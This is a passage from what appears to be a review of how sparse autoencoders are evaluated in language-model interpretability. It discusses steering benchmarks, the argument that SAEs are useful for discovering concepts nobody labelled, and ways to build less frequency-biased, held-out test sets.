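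Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, present evidence that the choice and labelling of latents were part of the problem. They used labelled data both to select latents and to describe them, and SAEs then came close to AxBench's results for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights. They call the paper a partial rebuttal of AxBench. Their results show that SAEs contain better steering directions than the original comparison suggested, but not how often an SAE has a good latent for a concept that someone else has chosen. Using labels to select latents also removes some of the advantage SAEs have over supervised methods.

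### Are known concepts the wrong test?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, develop the objection that SAEs are most useful for finding things that nobody thought to label. They point out that the negative results come from tasks that begin with a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or steering a model to be less sycophantic. In discovery, the concept is the output. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a news headline. The answer may be a familiar idea, such as surprise, but the researcher didn't know in advance that it was the answer.

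They give two main examples. In one, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. In the other, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed it. The researchers also found that the model added 36 and 59 partly through a unit for adding roughly 40 to roughly 50, a property that probably no one would have thought to test for.

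Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. Once researchers have used it to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. But in detection, every failure to fire is an error in the result.

Peng and colleagues anticipate two objections. The first is that the most important problems involve known concepts, such as steering a model away from a particular behaviour. They answer that social science, medicine and the auditing of AI systems are full of questions whose answers nobody can name in advance. The second is that the division between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, and they agree that SAEs may also turn out to be useful for known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose negative results are among those under discussion, also see a possible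 advantage for SAEs with known concepts, because an SAE can break a prediction down into several separate features, whereas a single dense probe gives one broad direction.

A stronger reply is that researchers can't use an SAE to discover a concept for which it has no latent. Labelling the data afterwards catches false leads, but it can't reveal omissions. If ten concepts affect clicks and the SAE has latents for four, researchers may confirm all four and have no sign of the other six. The latents also need to be precise. Peng and colleagues themselves point out that if the "rabbit" unit had responded to all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had planned the rhyme. Known-variable tests measure whether an SAE has latents for known concepts and how precise those latents are, so they remain relevant to discovery even if nobody would use an SAE to detect a profession.

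How relevant labelled tests are depends on what someone wants to discover. In the study of headlines, a latent only has to describe something real about the texts, whether or not the language model has a matching feature. An explanation of how a model plans a rhyme needs a latent that matches something the model uses. In both cases, an SAE is most valuable for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, which labelled tests leave out. A high score on known concepts is therefore only limited evidence that an SAE will find new ones, though a low score is still a reason for concern.

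### Drawing a better sample

Researchers could reduce the bias from frequency by starting with complete lists, such as all the chemical elements or all the countries in an atlas. They would count how often each member appears in the SAE's training text, check that the language model answers questions about it correctly, and report recall separately for each frequency band. Readers could then weight the bands to suit their purpose. RAVEL's list of 3,552 cities would be a good place to start, if researchers kept the obscure cities that pass this check as well as the famous ones.

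Researchers don't have to search a billion texts for examples of a rare concept, because a language model can write them. Wu and colleagues paid less than \$0.00006 per generated example, so 144 examples cost less than a cent. But generated texts may express a concept more obviously than natural ones, which would make the test easier again. Researchers could check for this by testing common concepts on both kinds of text.

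Holding out whole families of concepts would guard against a different problem, tuning an SAE to suit the test. Researchers would develop a design using some families and report its score on others chosen in advance. Dalili and Mahdavi's results show why new words from the same family aren't enough. At an L0 of 30, reducing their groups from six directions to two cut absorption on letters from 14.9% to 7.7%, but raised it on the other families from 7.9% to 19.3%. Someone who tuned the design on letters would have chosen groups of two, even if the final letter test used held-out words. Part of the rise may again come from the different scoring units.

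The people who choose the concepts should also not know which latents the SAE has. If they need to take concepts from SAE labels, they could use the labels of several SAEs and test each SAE on the others' concepts. A concept that one SAE has and another lacks would then count as a miss for the second. This would still not reveal concepts that every SAE misses, most of which will be rare if the SAEs all favour frequent features.
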